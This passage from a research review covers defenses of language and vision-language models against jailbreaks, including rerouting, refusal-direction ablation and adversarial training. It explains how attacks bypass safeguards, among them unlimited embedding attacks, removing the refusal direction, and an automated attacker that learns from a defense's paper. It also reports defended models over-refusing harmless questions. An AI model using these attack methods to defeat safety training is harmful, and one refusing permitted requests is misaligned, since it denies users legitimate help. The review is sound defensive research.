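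Let *h* be an activation in the frozen copy and *h*′ the same activation in the copy with adapters. For a harmful example *x<sub>s</sub>* and a harmless example *x<sub>r</sub>*, the two losses are

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \|h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\|_2$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the harmful loss stops falling once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Without ReLU, training could push the activation toward the opposite direction, which would still carry the original information with its sign reversed. The harmful loss does not depend on the length of the activations, whereas the harmless loss penalizes any change in length or direction.

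The total loss at step *t* of *T* is

$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

where α sets the overall scale. The following step uses α = 5 and *T* = 150, with invented activations:

1. At step 15, the weights are *c<sub>s</sub>* = 5 × (1 − 15/300) = 4.75 and *c<sub>r</sub>* = 5 × 15/300 = 0.25.
2. Both copies read a harmful example. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.8, which means that training has turned the activation by about 37 degrees.
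3. Both copies read a harmless example. Suppose its activation has drifted by a distance of 0.3.
4. The total is 4.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 3.875.
5. Update the adapters to lower the total. The harmful loss has 19 times the weight of the harmless one, so the update mostly turns the harmful activation further.

By step 150, both weights are 2.5. If the cosine similarity has fallen to 0.05 and the harmless drift has grown to 0.6, the total is 0.125 + 1.5 = 1.625, almost all of it from the harmless example. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and later mainly repairs the harmless ones.

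Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations toward random vectors. On Llama-3, two versions failed to converge, and a third left an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, a fixed random target gave better protection than the cosine loss but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1.

### Results on text models

For the text models, the loss acts at layers 10 and 20, and the adapters cover every layer up to 20. Training runs for 150 steps with a batch size of 16 and takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The table gives attack success rates in percent, scored by the HarmBench classifier and checked by hand. The steering attack acts on ten layers. The average covers these six tests and four others.

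| Test | Mistral-7B | Mistral with R2D2 | Mistral rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
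| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench (0–10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2, which trains against GCG, resisted GCG better than rerouting did but was much worse against most other attacks. Rerouting does not train against any attack, so its training could not favor one. On Mistral, it was weakest against PAIR, as CAT was. The large drop in the success of embedding attacks is encouraging for vision-language models.

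### The LLaVA-NeXT experiment

Zou and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. To create harmful examples with images, they used a LLaVA model to describe photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. An uncensored language model then read each description and wrote related harmful requests and answers. None of the training images had adversarial changes to their pixels. Training alternated between these examples and the text-only ones, and the researchers added ordinary conversations from LLaVA-Instruct about images to the retain set.

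The image encoder and projector stayed frozen. The adapters were in layers 14 to 16, and the loss on harmful examples was computed only at layer 16, at positions after the image embeddings. This placement is consistent with the evidence on where visual information mixes with text in LLaVA-1.5.

The test used 133 pairs of images and harmful requests, 54 from HarmBench and 79 from MM-SafetyBench. Zou and colleagues picked the most clearly harmful requests and excluded requests to solve CAPTCHAs. The attacker had access to the model's weights and changed pixels by up to 32/255, using 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent to make the model start its answer by complying. The researchers judged the answers by hand. They compared the rerouted model with the original model alone and with the original given a safety prompt that told it to refuse unsafe questions and explain why. The first two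 rows give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. MMMU tests understanding of images across academic subjects, and LLaVA-Wild scores conversations about images.

| Test | Original | Safety prompt | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Attacked image | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |
| MMMU | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Rerouting reduced the number of requests that succeeded under attack from 121 to 19, and the number that succeeded with unaltered images from 103 to 3. The safety prompt worked fairly well with unaltered images but gave no protection once the attacker changed the image. FARE, by contrast, did not stop requests that succeeded with unaltered images.

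Protection varied by subject. Of the 19 successful attacks, eight concerned illegal activity, five fraud and four physical harm. None of the 22 requests for hate speech or the five for malware succeeded, although five is too few to establish much.

The usefulness results are good, but neither benchmark contains many harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to safely store a gun shown in a photograph, so over-refusal could have risen unnoticed. In the text models, refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

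### Image jailbreaks left untested

Zou and colleagues did not test FigStep or report separate results for words inside pictures. Some of their MM-SafetyBench images probably contain harmful keywords, but the combined score doesn't show whether results differed for those images. The type of picture can make a large difference. In *SafePTR* (2025), the undefended LLaVA-1.5 7B gave harmful answers to 50% of requests about illegal activity when the picture showed typed words, 59% when it was a generated picture, and 87% when it was a generated picture with a typed caption.

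The experiment also omits universal images that work across many requests, unlimited pixel changes, and attacks that optimize the image and text together. Zou and colleagues tested embedding and steering attacks only on the text models. They also did not compare rerouting with adversarial training on LLaVA-NeXT, so the results don't establish which would protect this model better.

The image attack was also poorly suited to this defense because it was optimized to produce a compliant opening. That is often enough to defeat refusal training, but a rerouted model can begin to comply and then produce nonsense. In the prefilling tests on text models, the attacker wrote the compliant opening of the model's response and still succeeded less than 5% of the time. An attacker who knew about rerouting could instead optimize the image for the whole harmful answer, or for activations that stay close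 to their original direction.

Finally, the defense targets only harmful answers. Zou and colleagues note that it would not stop an attacker from making a model misclassify an image, because no class label is harmful in itself. For example, an attacker could still use an altered image to make the model misread a road sign.

### Separating harmful from sensitive content

A question such as "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" is harmless, but its activations may be close to those of a request for drug recipes. Rerouting has no loss that keeps the two apart. It can hold harmless activations in place only for examples like those in the retain set.

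Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, therefore added a third loss to rerouting. It uses sensitive but harmless questions with helpful answers, *x<sub>b</sub>*, and refusals of harmful requests, *x<sub>f</sub>*:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'(x_f),\, h(x_b))\big)$$

The loss pushes the activations of refusals to be orthogonal to those of helpful answers to sensitive questions. It uses refusals because rerouting, combined with the retain set, moves most harmful activations toward those of refusals.

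Lu, Liu and colleagues focused on jailbreaks spread over several turns. They trained both X-Boundary and ordinary rerouting on harmful conversations as well as single requests. The table shows the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, and the average share of harmless questions refused across four over-refusal tests, calculated from their results.

| Model | ActorAttack: original | Rerouting | X-Boundary | Harmless refused: original | Rerouting | X-Boundary |
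|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 9.4 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 31.1 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 45.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 4.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 |

X-Boundary removed most of the over-refusal that rerouting had caused, with little or no loss of protection. Some of the improvement came from better data. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding sensitive but harmless questions to the retain set cut refusals on OR-Bench from 34% to 6%, but those questions came from the same source as the test. The extra data made little difference on XSTest and OKTest, which are handwritten. Adding the separation loss then lowered refusals from 18% to 10% on XSTest and from 28% to 17% on OKTest, so the loss seems to help with questions unlike those in training.

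The difference was even larger on two small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. On a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, ordinary rerouting reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 13.3%. On a similar Qwen model, the rate fell from 60.4% to 57.9% with rerouting and to 20.8% with X-Boundary. Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models represent content differently and that X-Boundary learns faster. On ordinary models, X-Boundary converged in 18% to 26% fewer steps.

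Ordinary rerouting may need more training on some models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports that newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models needed 500 steps to reroute harmful activations while keeping harmless ones intact, more than three times the 150 that Zou and colleagues used. *HARC* (2026) trained its own rerouted Llama-3.1-8B for the original 150 steps, but with harmful examples from a different dataset. Two studies that compare a new method with "circuit breakers" may therefore be using quite different versions of that baseline.

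Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, proposed a more general loss. For a harmful example, it has the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h', p) - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

where *d* measures distance, *p* is a target and *m* is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new activation *h*′ is closer to the target than to the original activation *h* by at least *m*. A second loss of the same kind covers harmless examples. Together they gather harmful activations in one region and keep harmless ones out of it. Simko and colleagues show that the ordinary rerouting loss is a special case that does neither, and they report better robustness against embedding attacks without a loss of standard performance.

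### Pushing activations farther away

Rerouting turns a harmful activation by up to 90 degrees. RepBend, introduced by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, moves it as far away as it can. Let *v<sub>s</sub>* be the change in the activations on safe text and *v<sub>u</sub>* the change on unsafe text. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha\|v_u\|_2 - \beta\,C + \gamma\,D$$

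*C* is the average cosine similarity between the new activations for different harmful requests. Rewarding this similarity draws the activations toward a common direction, which should make the model refuse consistently instead of writing nonsense. *D* measures how much the model's output probabilities on safe text have changed. The training acts on layers 20 and above, which are later layers than those in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

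Like one part of CAT's loss, the term −α‖*v<sub>u</sub>*‖ has no lower bound, so the other terms have to balance it. Yousefpour and colleagues found that results were sometimes sensitive to the weights α, β and γ.

They compared RepBend with the rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released and with versions they retrained themselves. The attack column averages eight tests, and the ability column eight benchmarks. "Harmless answered" is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the WildJailbreak dataset that the model answered.

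| Model | Version | Attack success | Harmless answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 60.6 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Rerouted, released | 11.7 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Rerouted, retrained | 19.2 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | RepBend | 3.2 | 93.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 34.0 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rerouted, released | 8.0 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
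| Llama-3-8B | Rerouted, retrained | 8.6 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RepBend | 3.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

RepBend's largest advantage was against embedding attacks, which succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the RepBend version of Mistral, compared with 21.7% for the released rerouted model and 55.8% for the retrained one. On Llama-3, these attacks succeeded on 3.3% of requests to the RepBend model and 41.7% to the retrained rerouted model. However, the retrained rerouted Llama-3 resisted one collection of jailbreak prompts better than the RepBend model did, and the released rerouted version resisted prefilling slightly better.

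The two rerouted versions of each model differ almost as much as the methods do. The released Llama-3 answered barely half of the harmless requests, and the retrained one answered 89%. Yousefpour and colleagues also took some of their training data from WildJailbreak, which could explain why their own models recognized its harmless requests. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) likewise says that the results of rerouting depend largely on its pre-built datasets.

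RepBend was less successful on the small model Gemma-2-2B, where it received less tuning. The success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 11.6% to 6.6%, but the model also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8% to 82.8%. Qwen2.5-14B answered almost as many harmless requests as before. Yousefpour and colleagues tested only text models and found that further training on unsafe data could restore the harmful behavior.

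### Agents and audio models

Rerouting can also target harmful actions. Zou and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B on harmful function calls, the commands an AI agent uses to do things like send an email or open a web page. They then tested the model on 100 harmful requests, such as sending a fraudulent message about a lottery prize. The original model complied with 58 requests, a version given a safety prompt complied with 29, and the rerouted model complied with 8. When the test forced the model to begin with the function's name, the numbers rose to 82, 78 and 14. The score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. All the harmful requests came directly from the user, so the test did not cover instructions that an attacker places in the web pages and screenshots an agent reads.

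Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, adapted the idea to models that take speech as input. Their method moves harmful activations toward refusal instead of merely away from their original direction:

1. Play the original model a harmful spoken question, together with a written instruction to refuse, and record the final activation.
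2. Subtract the activation for a similar harmless question, such as how to teach a dog to befriend cats instead of killing them.
3. Average the difference over 700 pairs, and keep only the coordinates that most increase the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal.
4. Train the model to shift its activations by this vector on harmful questions and by the opposite vector on harmless ones.

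The training also penalizes large changes to the weights. The next table compares this method with a simpler one that trains the model on the same questions to predict the right first word. Harmful questions came as audio with a written prompt.

| Model | Version | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Speech chat (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | Original | 56.7 | 1.1 | 6.03 |
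| Qwen-Audio | First-word training | 7.6 | 7.8 | 5.56 |
| Qwen-Audio | Activation training | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Original | 28.1 | 1.3 | 6.86 |
| Qwen2-Audio | First-word training | 2.6 | 10.1 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Activation training | 5.9 | 2.1 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Original | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | First-word training | 2.2 | 6.2 | 5.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Activation training | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.53 |

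Changing the activations caused less over-refusal in all three models, but protected Qwen2-Audio somewhat less well. Yang and colleagues tested only plain questions read by a speech synthesizer, with no optimized audio. Since their method changes the activation that predicts the first word, it may also do little against an attacker who supplies the beginning of the answer.

### Whether the attack matters

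To work across attacks, rerouting requires only that the activations behind a harmful answer be similar enough, not identical, for the same adapters to disrupt all of them. Attention lets every position in the answer draw on the prompt and the image, so the activations behind the same harmful sentence differ from one attack to another. Zou and colleagues' claim that rerouting is "attack-agnostic" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

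The results on unseen attacks suggest that harmful answers often share recognizable features in the model's activations, even when different attacks produce them. An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports this. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to recognize harmful activations. Whenever the classifier flagged a token, the system stopped and gave a refusal. Across five tests on Mistral, this reduced the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, close to the 11.2% for rerouting, with about the same share of ordinary requests refused. On Llama-3, the rate fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier, and might have been able to hide these features if they had.

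Multi-turn attacks provide the clearest evidence of the limits of representation rerouting. When Lu, Liu and colleagues rerouted Qwen2.5-7B using only single harmful requests and their answers, ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 76% to 63%. Adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data lowered it to 15.5%. This suggests that the route to a harmful answer matters, since single requests should otherwise have given more of this protection. The training conversations came from the same work as ActorAttack, which probably exaggerates the effect. But the added data also lowered the success rate of Crescendo, an attack from different researchers, from 30% to 12%. Crescendo starts with harmless questions, such as what the Finns used for defense in the Winter War, and gradually moves toward a harmful request. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn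 Jailbreaks* (2025) describes it as highly effective even against rerouted models. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that adding an image can move a harmful request into an internal state distinct from those of harmless requests and refused requests. The model still seems to detect the harm, because its answers often contain safety warnings. Rerouting therefore has a representation of harm to act on, but the separate state suggests that training on text examples alone might not be enough. Zou and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT on text and images together and did not measure how much each contributed.

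Even if rerouting were independent of the attack, its protection would still depend on the kinds of harm used in training. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful set into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strongest for the category used in training. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized to other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. A developer therefore can't train on just a handful of harmful answers in place of a wide collection of attacks.

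In theory, rerouting should still defend against FigStep better than training on small perturbations does, because instructions written in an image must produce the same kind of harmful answer to be useful to the attacker. The LLaVA-NeXT experiment, which trained on everyday photographs, could have tested this prediction directly with images of written instructions.

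## Analyses of what training changes inside the model

A defense may lower attack success rates because the model has learned to detect harm more reliably, or only because it has learned to output apologies more often. The rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and researchers have looked for evidence in the model's hidden activations. Comparing activations with behavior can establish only a correlation, so the stronger studies also change the activations and check whether the behavior changes.

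### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at several positions after the instruction, then used other prompts to pick the vector that controlled refusal best. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the calculation:

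1. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (7, 1) and (3, 9), which average (5, 5).
2. Two harmless prompts produce (3, 0) and (1, 2), which average (2, 1).
3. The difference *r* is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8).
4. The first harmful prompt has a component of 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 along this direction.
5. Subtracting that component gives (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), which has no component left along *r̂*.

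When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position, the models complied with most harmful requests. When they added *r* to the activations on harmless requests, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore affects refusal. Removing it did little damage to general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU without the direction and 79.9 with it.

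The direction's meaning is less certain. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal even if others also affect it.

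### Training a model to refuse without it

If different jailbreaks all weaken the refusal direction, a developer could imitate them during training by removing that direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*.

They first collected prompts with which GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks had succeeded, and measured how each attack moved the average activation. All four moved it against the refusal direction, far more consistently than chance would predict. To test whether this shift caused the jailbreaks to succeed, they restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests and left the rest of the activation as the attack had made it. With that component restored, the attacks mostly failed.

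The restoration experiment is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse a question about yoga, so restoring it might also stop a jailbreak that worked in some other way. The case for a shared mechanism is still good, because the attacks weaken the direction and removing it is enough to make a model comply.

Yu and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. Refusal directions from the last few layers were nearly the most damaging of the 100 vectors. However, random vectors are weak attacks, so this does not show that removing the direction is as harmful as an optimized latent attack.

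Their training method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, calculate the refusal direction again from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations.
2. With a probability of one half, remove the direction from the activations on harmful requests, usually in the last 75% of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway.
4. Train it on harmless requests as usual, with the direction in place.

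Like latent adversarial training, ReFAT perturbs hidden activations, but it uses a subtraction instead of searching for the worst perturbation. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The upper rows show attack success rates in percent, averaged over three judges. The "latent" model is the one that Sheshadri and colleagues released, so its training data differed from that of the other models. In the last attack, the attacker removes the refusal direction.

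| Test | Original | Refusal training | CAT | Latent | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10.4 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
| MT-Bench (0–10) | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.94 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| Harmless XSTest answered | 97.2 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

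ReFAT did best against PAIR, the attack that had been hardest for CAT. On Mistral, PAIR's success rate was 69.7% originally, 45.7% after CAT and 21.8% after ReFAT. Rewriting a request may weaken the refusal direction regardless of how far it moves the embeddings, which would explain ReFAT's advantage. ReFAT had no advantage against GCG on Llama-3. ReFAT trains against removal of the refusal direction, so its result in the "direction removed" row is unsurprising.

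Latent training made the model more robust to most prompts, but in that row it still gave harmful answers to 45% of requests after one direction was removed. Its refusals must therefore still depend heavily on that direction.

ReFAT's failures show a limit of using a single refusal direction. Some successful GCG prompts made the model answer in Italian or slang, whereas the harmless instructions used to compute the direction were in ordinary English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied language.

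### Latent training concentrates refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that training under varied disturbances concentrated refusal in few directions, although one might expect it to spread refusal over many and leave no single one to remove. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with embedding attacks, and one trained with untargeted latent attacks at layer 4.

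For each version, they subtracted the activations on 100 harmless instructions from those on 100 harmful ones, pair by pair. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors, ordered by how much variation each accounts for.

| Version | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding attacks | 44% | 5% | 49% |
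| Latent attacks | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Most of the change is in the second direction, so latent training seems to have made the representation two-dimensional more than it sharpened a single direction. The percentages reflect every difference between the two sets of instructions, including topic and wording, so they do not directly measure refusal.

Abbas and colleagues removed refusal directions from three versions of the model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each version still refused. They calculated the directions at layer 14, where removal worked best in all three versions, and also tested directions from one version on another.

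| Version tested | Its own direction removed | The original's direction removed | The latent version's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding attacks | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent attacks | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training makes a model more vulnerable to removing its own refusal direction. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance, but the gap between 16.9% and 38.1% is too large for that. Directions taken from the other two versions worked better on the model trained on embedding attacks than its own direction did, so its own was probably a poor estimate of what controls refusal there. That model's 38.1% therefore does not show that training on embedding attacks made refusal hard to remove.

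Latent training looks better if we read down the columns. When the same borrowed direction was removed from all three versions, the latent version refused at least as often as the others. However, an attacker can extract an unusually effective direction from the latent version. The greater concentration may explain why, but Abbas and colleagues did not vary concentration separately, so the link is only a correlation. They also studied only one old model and one latent method, which used untargeted attacks on a single layer. Training with the targeted attacks of Sheshadri and colleagues might change refusal differently.

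### Whether images use the same mechanism

The important question for a vision-language model is whether training it to refuse harmful text more reliably also makes it refuse more reliably when the harmful content or the attack comes through an image.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests containing images with versions in which a caption replaced the image. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, a simple classifier using the model's activations separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for text, but only about 65% when the requests contained images. A classifier trained on text misclassified about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. Images shifted activations toward the safe side, and the shift aligned more closely with the direction from unsafe to safe in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones.

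They then removed only the part of the image's shift that lay along the safety direction. On LLaVA-1.5, FigStep's success rate fell from 62.4% to 8.5%, while the MM-Vet score barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. This supports a causal role for the shift, although they judged attack success by counting refusal phrases. The method also depends on a caption that conveys the harmful content.

Images affect refusal differently across models. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that an irrelevant image made four commercially hosted models refuse more, but lowered the refusal rate of Pixtral-12B by 33 percentage points. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that in Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images produced activations that pointed toward refusal. When they amplified the text refusal direction at one layer of that model,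 it refused 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average activation for plain colored images made safe and unsafe images easier to tell apart. With this correction, amplifying a direction calculated only from text increased refusals of unsafe images and videos in several models. Text and images therefore share at least part of a refusal mechanism, but applying a text direction to images without correction may cause severe over-refusal.

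Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed causal evidence in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They searched ten recent vision-language models for neurons (individual numbers computed within a layer) that cause refusal. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 per model. Setting these neurons to their average values on safe requests lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also lowered refusals by 20 points when the typed request was neutral and only the image was harmful, so the same neurons contribute to both kinds of refusal.

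An equivalent search using harmful images found at most nine neurons in any model. Disabling them often reduced refusals of similar images but had no consistent effect on new ones. Li and colleagues conclude that models represent visual safety across many more directions than text safety, at least 50 compared with about five. The evidence for these numbers is weaker. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the five text directions lowered refusals by only five points, so the effect said to "saturate" at five directions was very small to begin with.

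Harmful text inside an image seems to trigger the text refusal mechanism more easily than a harmful photograph does. Given the same neutral request, the ten models refused 10% to 93% of harmful photographs and 62% to 100% of images containing harmful text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) likewise found that harmful images activated the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B less than harmful text did. These comparisons suggest that better text refusal could help against FigStep but would help less against photographs whose danger is not described in words.

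None of the models in these comparisons had received embedding-space or latent adversarial training. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) did train three vision-language models against changes in prompt format, such as the position of the image. On one set of requests, this training reduced average attack success on LLaVA-1.5 from 75.0% to 2.6%. Before training, successful attacks had moved activations against the refusal direction, as in text models, but the researchers did not examine whether training changed that shift.

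Weng and colleagues plotted LLaVA-1.5's final-layer activations in two dimensions before and after adversarial training on pixels. In the original model, optimized images moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones. After adversarial training, the attacked requests lay closer to the harmful group, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers did not have this effect. This could mean that adversarial training restores the model's recognition of harm, or only that the model learned to refuse, since final-layer activations also reflect the answer it is about to give. Weng and colleagues did not test these explanations by changing the activations, and they did not plot the latent version of their training.

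The evidence therefore supports a partly shared refusal mechanism, but it does not show that one internal change protects against both text and image attacks. Researchers could test this by removing the text refusal direction from a vision-language model before and after latent adversarial training. If the training protects against both kinds of attack through that direction, removing the direction should undo the gains against both typed requests and optimized images.

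## Tests by attackers who know the defense

Developers mostly test their defenses with standard attacks designed for other models. A real attacker can read the paper describing a defense and tailor the attack to it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a test is convincing only if it uses adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power. Even if those attacks fail, someone else may still be able to break the defense. Most of the relevant adaptive tests were on text-only models, and rerouting has received the most attention.

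### Embedding attacks without a limit

Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests to their rerouted Mistral-7B and 9.6% to their rerouted Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these rates suspiciously low because, in other fields, an attack that can change continuous inputs without limit normally succeeds every time. Using the weights of both models, they reran the attack with the original code and judge, the HarmBench classifier.

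Changing the attack's optimizer and starting point raised its success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3 without extra computation. Schwinn and Geisler, who did not tune any settings, then had the attacked model write 20 answers to each request, one after every five steps of the attack. With 20 chances per request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests to both models.

Part of the final increase comes from the more generous counting rule. The judge's errors also add up over 20 answers, so Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers it had labeled harmful and 20 it had labeled harmless. They found one harmless answer in the first group and three harmful answers in the second. The request that produced the mislabeled harmless answer also produced harmful ones, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the result.

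The experiment shows more about the original attack than about rerouting. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time on three models without rerouting, and Xhonneux and colleagues had already broken all their CAT models by removing the limit on the embedding attack. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem gives a reason to expect this, since for any output at the final layer, some set of embeddings can produce it. Schwinn and Geisler therefore suggest using unlimited embedding attacks as a sanity check, because an attack that fails is probably too weak. They did not measure how large a change the attack needed, which would have shown whether rerouting makes the attack harder.

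Attacks on hidden activations are also powerful. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) dictated up to 1,000 tokens of a model's output by controlling a small share of its activations. The number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of positions the attacker controlled. An image fills 576 positions in LLaVA-1.5, but an attacker who can change only pixels has much less control over the activations there.

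The goal of the attack matters too. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) point out that the attacks in the original evaluation tried to elicit a particular compliant opening. They call the rerouted model moderately vulnerable to attacks that aim for a different opening, though they tested this on only one request. They also found it highly vulnerable to attacks guided by its internal activations, even when the attack had to read as fluent text.

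### Text attacks that learn

An attacker does not need to change embeddings to defeat rerouting. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, including rerouting but not embedding-space or latent adversarial training. Against rerouting, they used a second language model, one without safety training, to write prompts:

1. The attacking model receives the methods section of the paper that describes the defense.
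2. It writes a prompt, then sees the defended model's answer and a score.
3. It revises the prompt, for five rounds in total. The best score of the five counts.
4. It repeats this in 32 separate sessions for each request, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful kinds of prompt more likely.

The score combined the HarmBench classifier's output with the probability that the defended model assigned to a chosen harmful text. The attacker therefore needed the model's output probabilities, but not its weights or gradients. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

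This result is more serious than breaking a defense with unlimited embedding attacks, because the attacker only wrote text. However, 32 sessions of five rounds total 160 prompts per request, and a service might notice that many. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defense was to break, so the result doesn't show whether rerouting made the attack harder.

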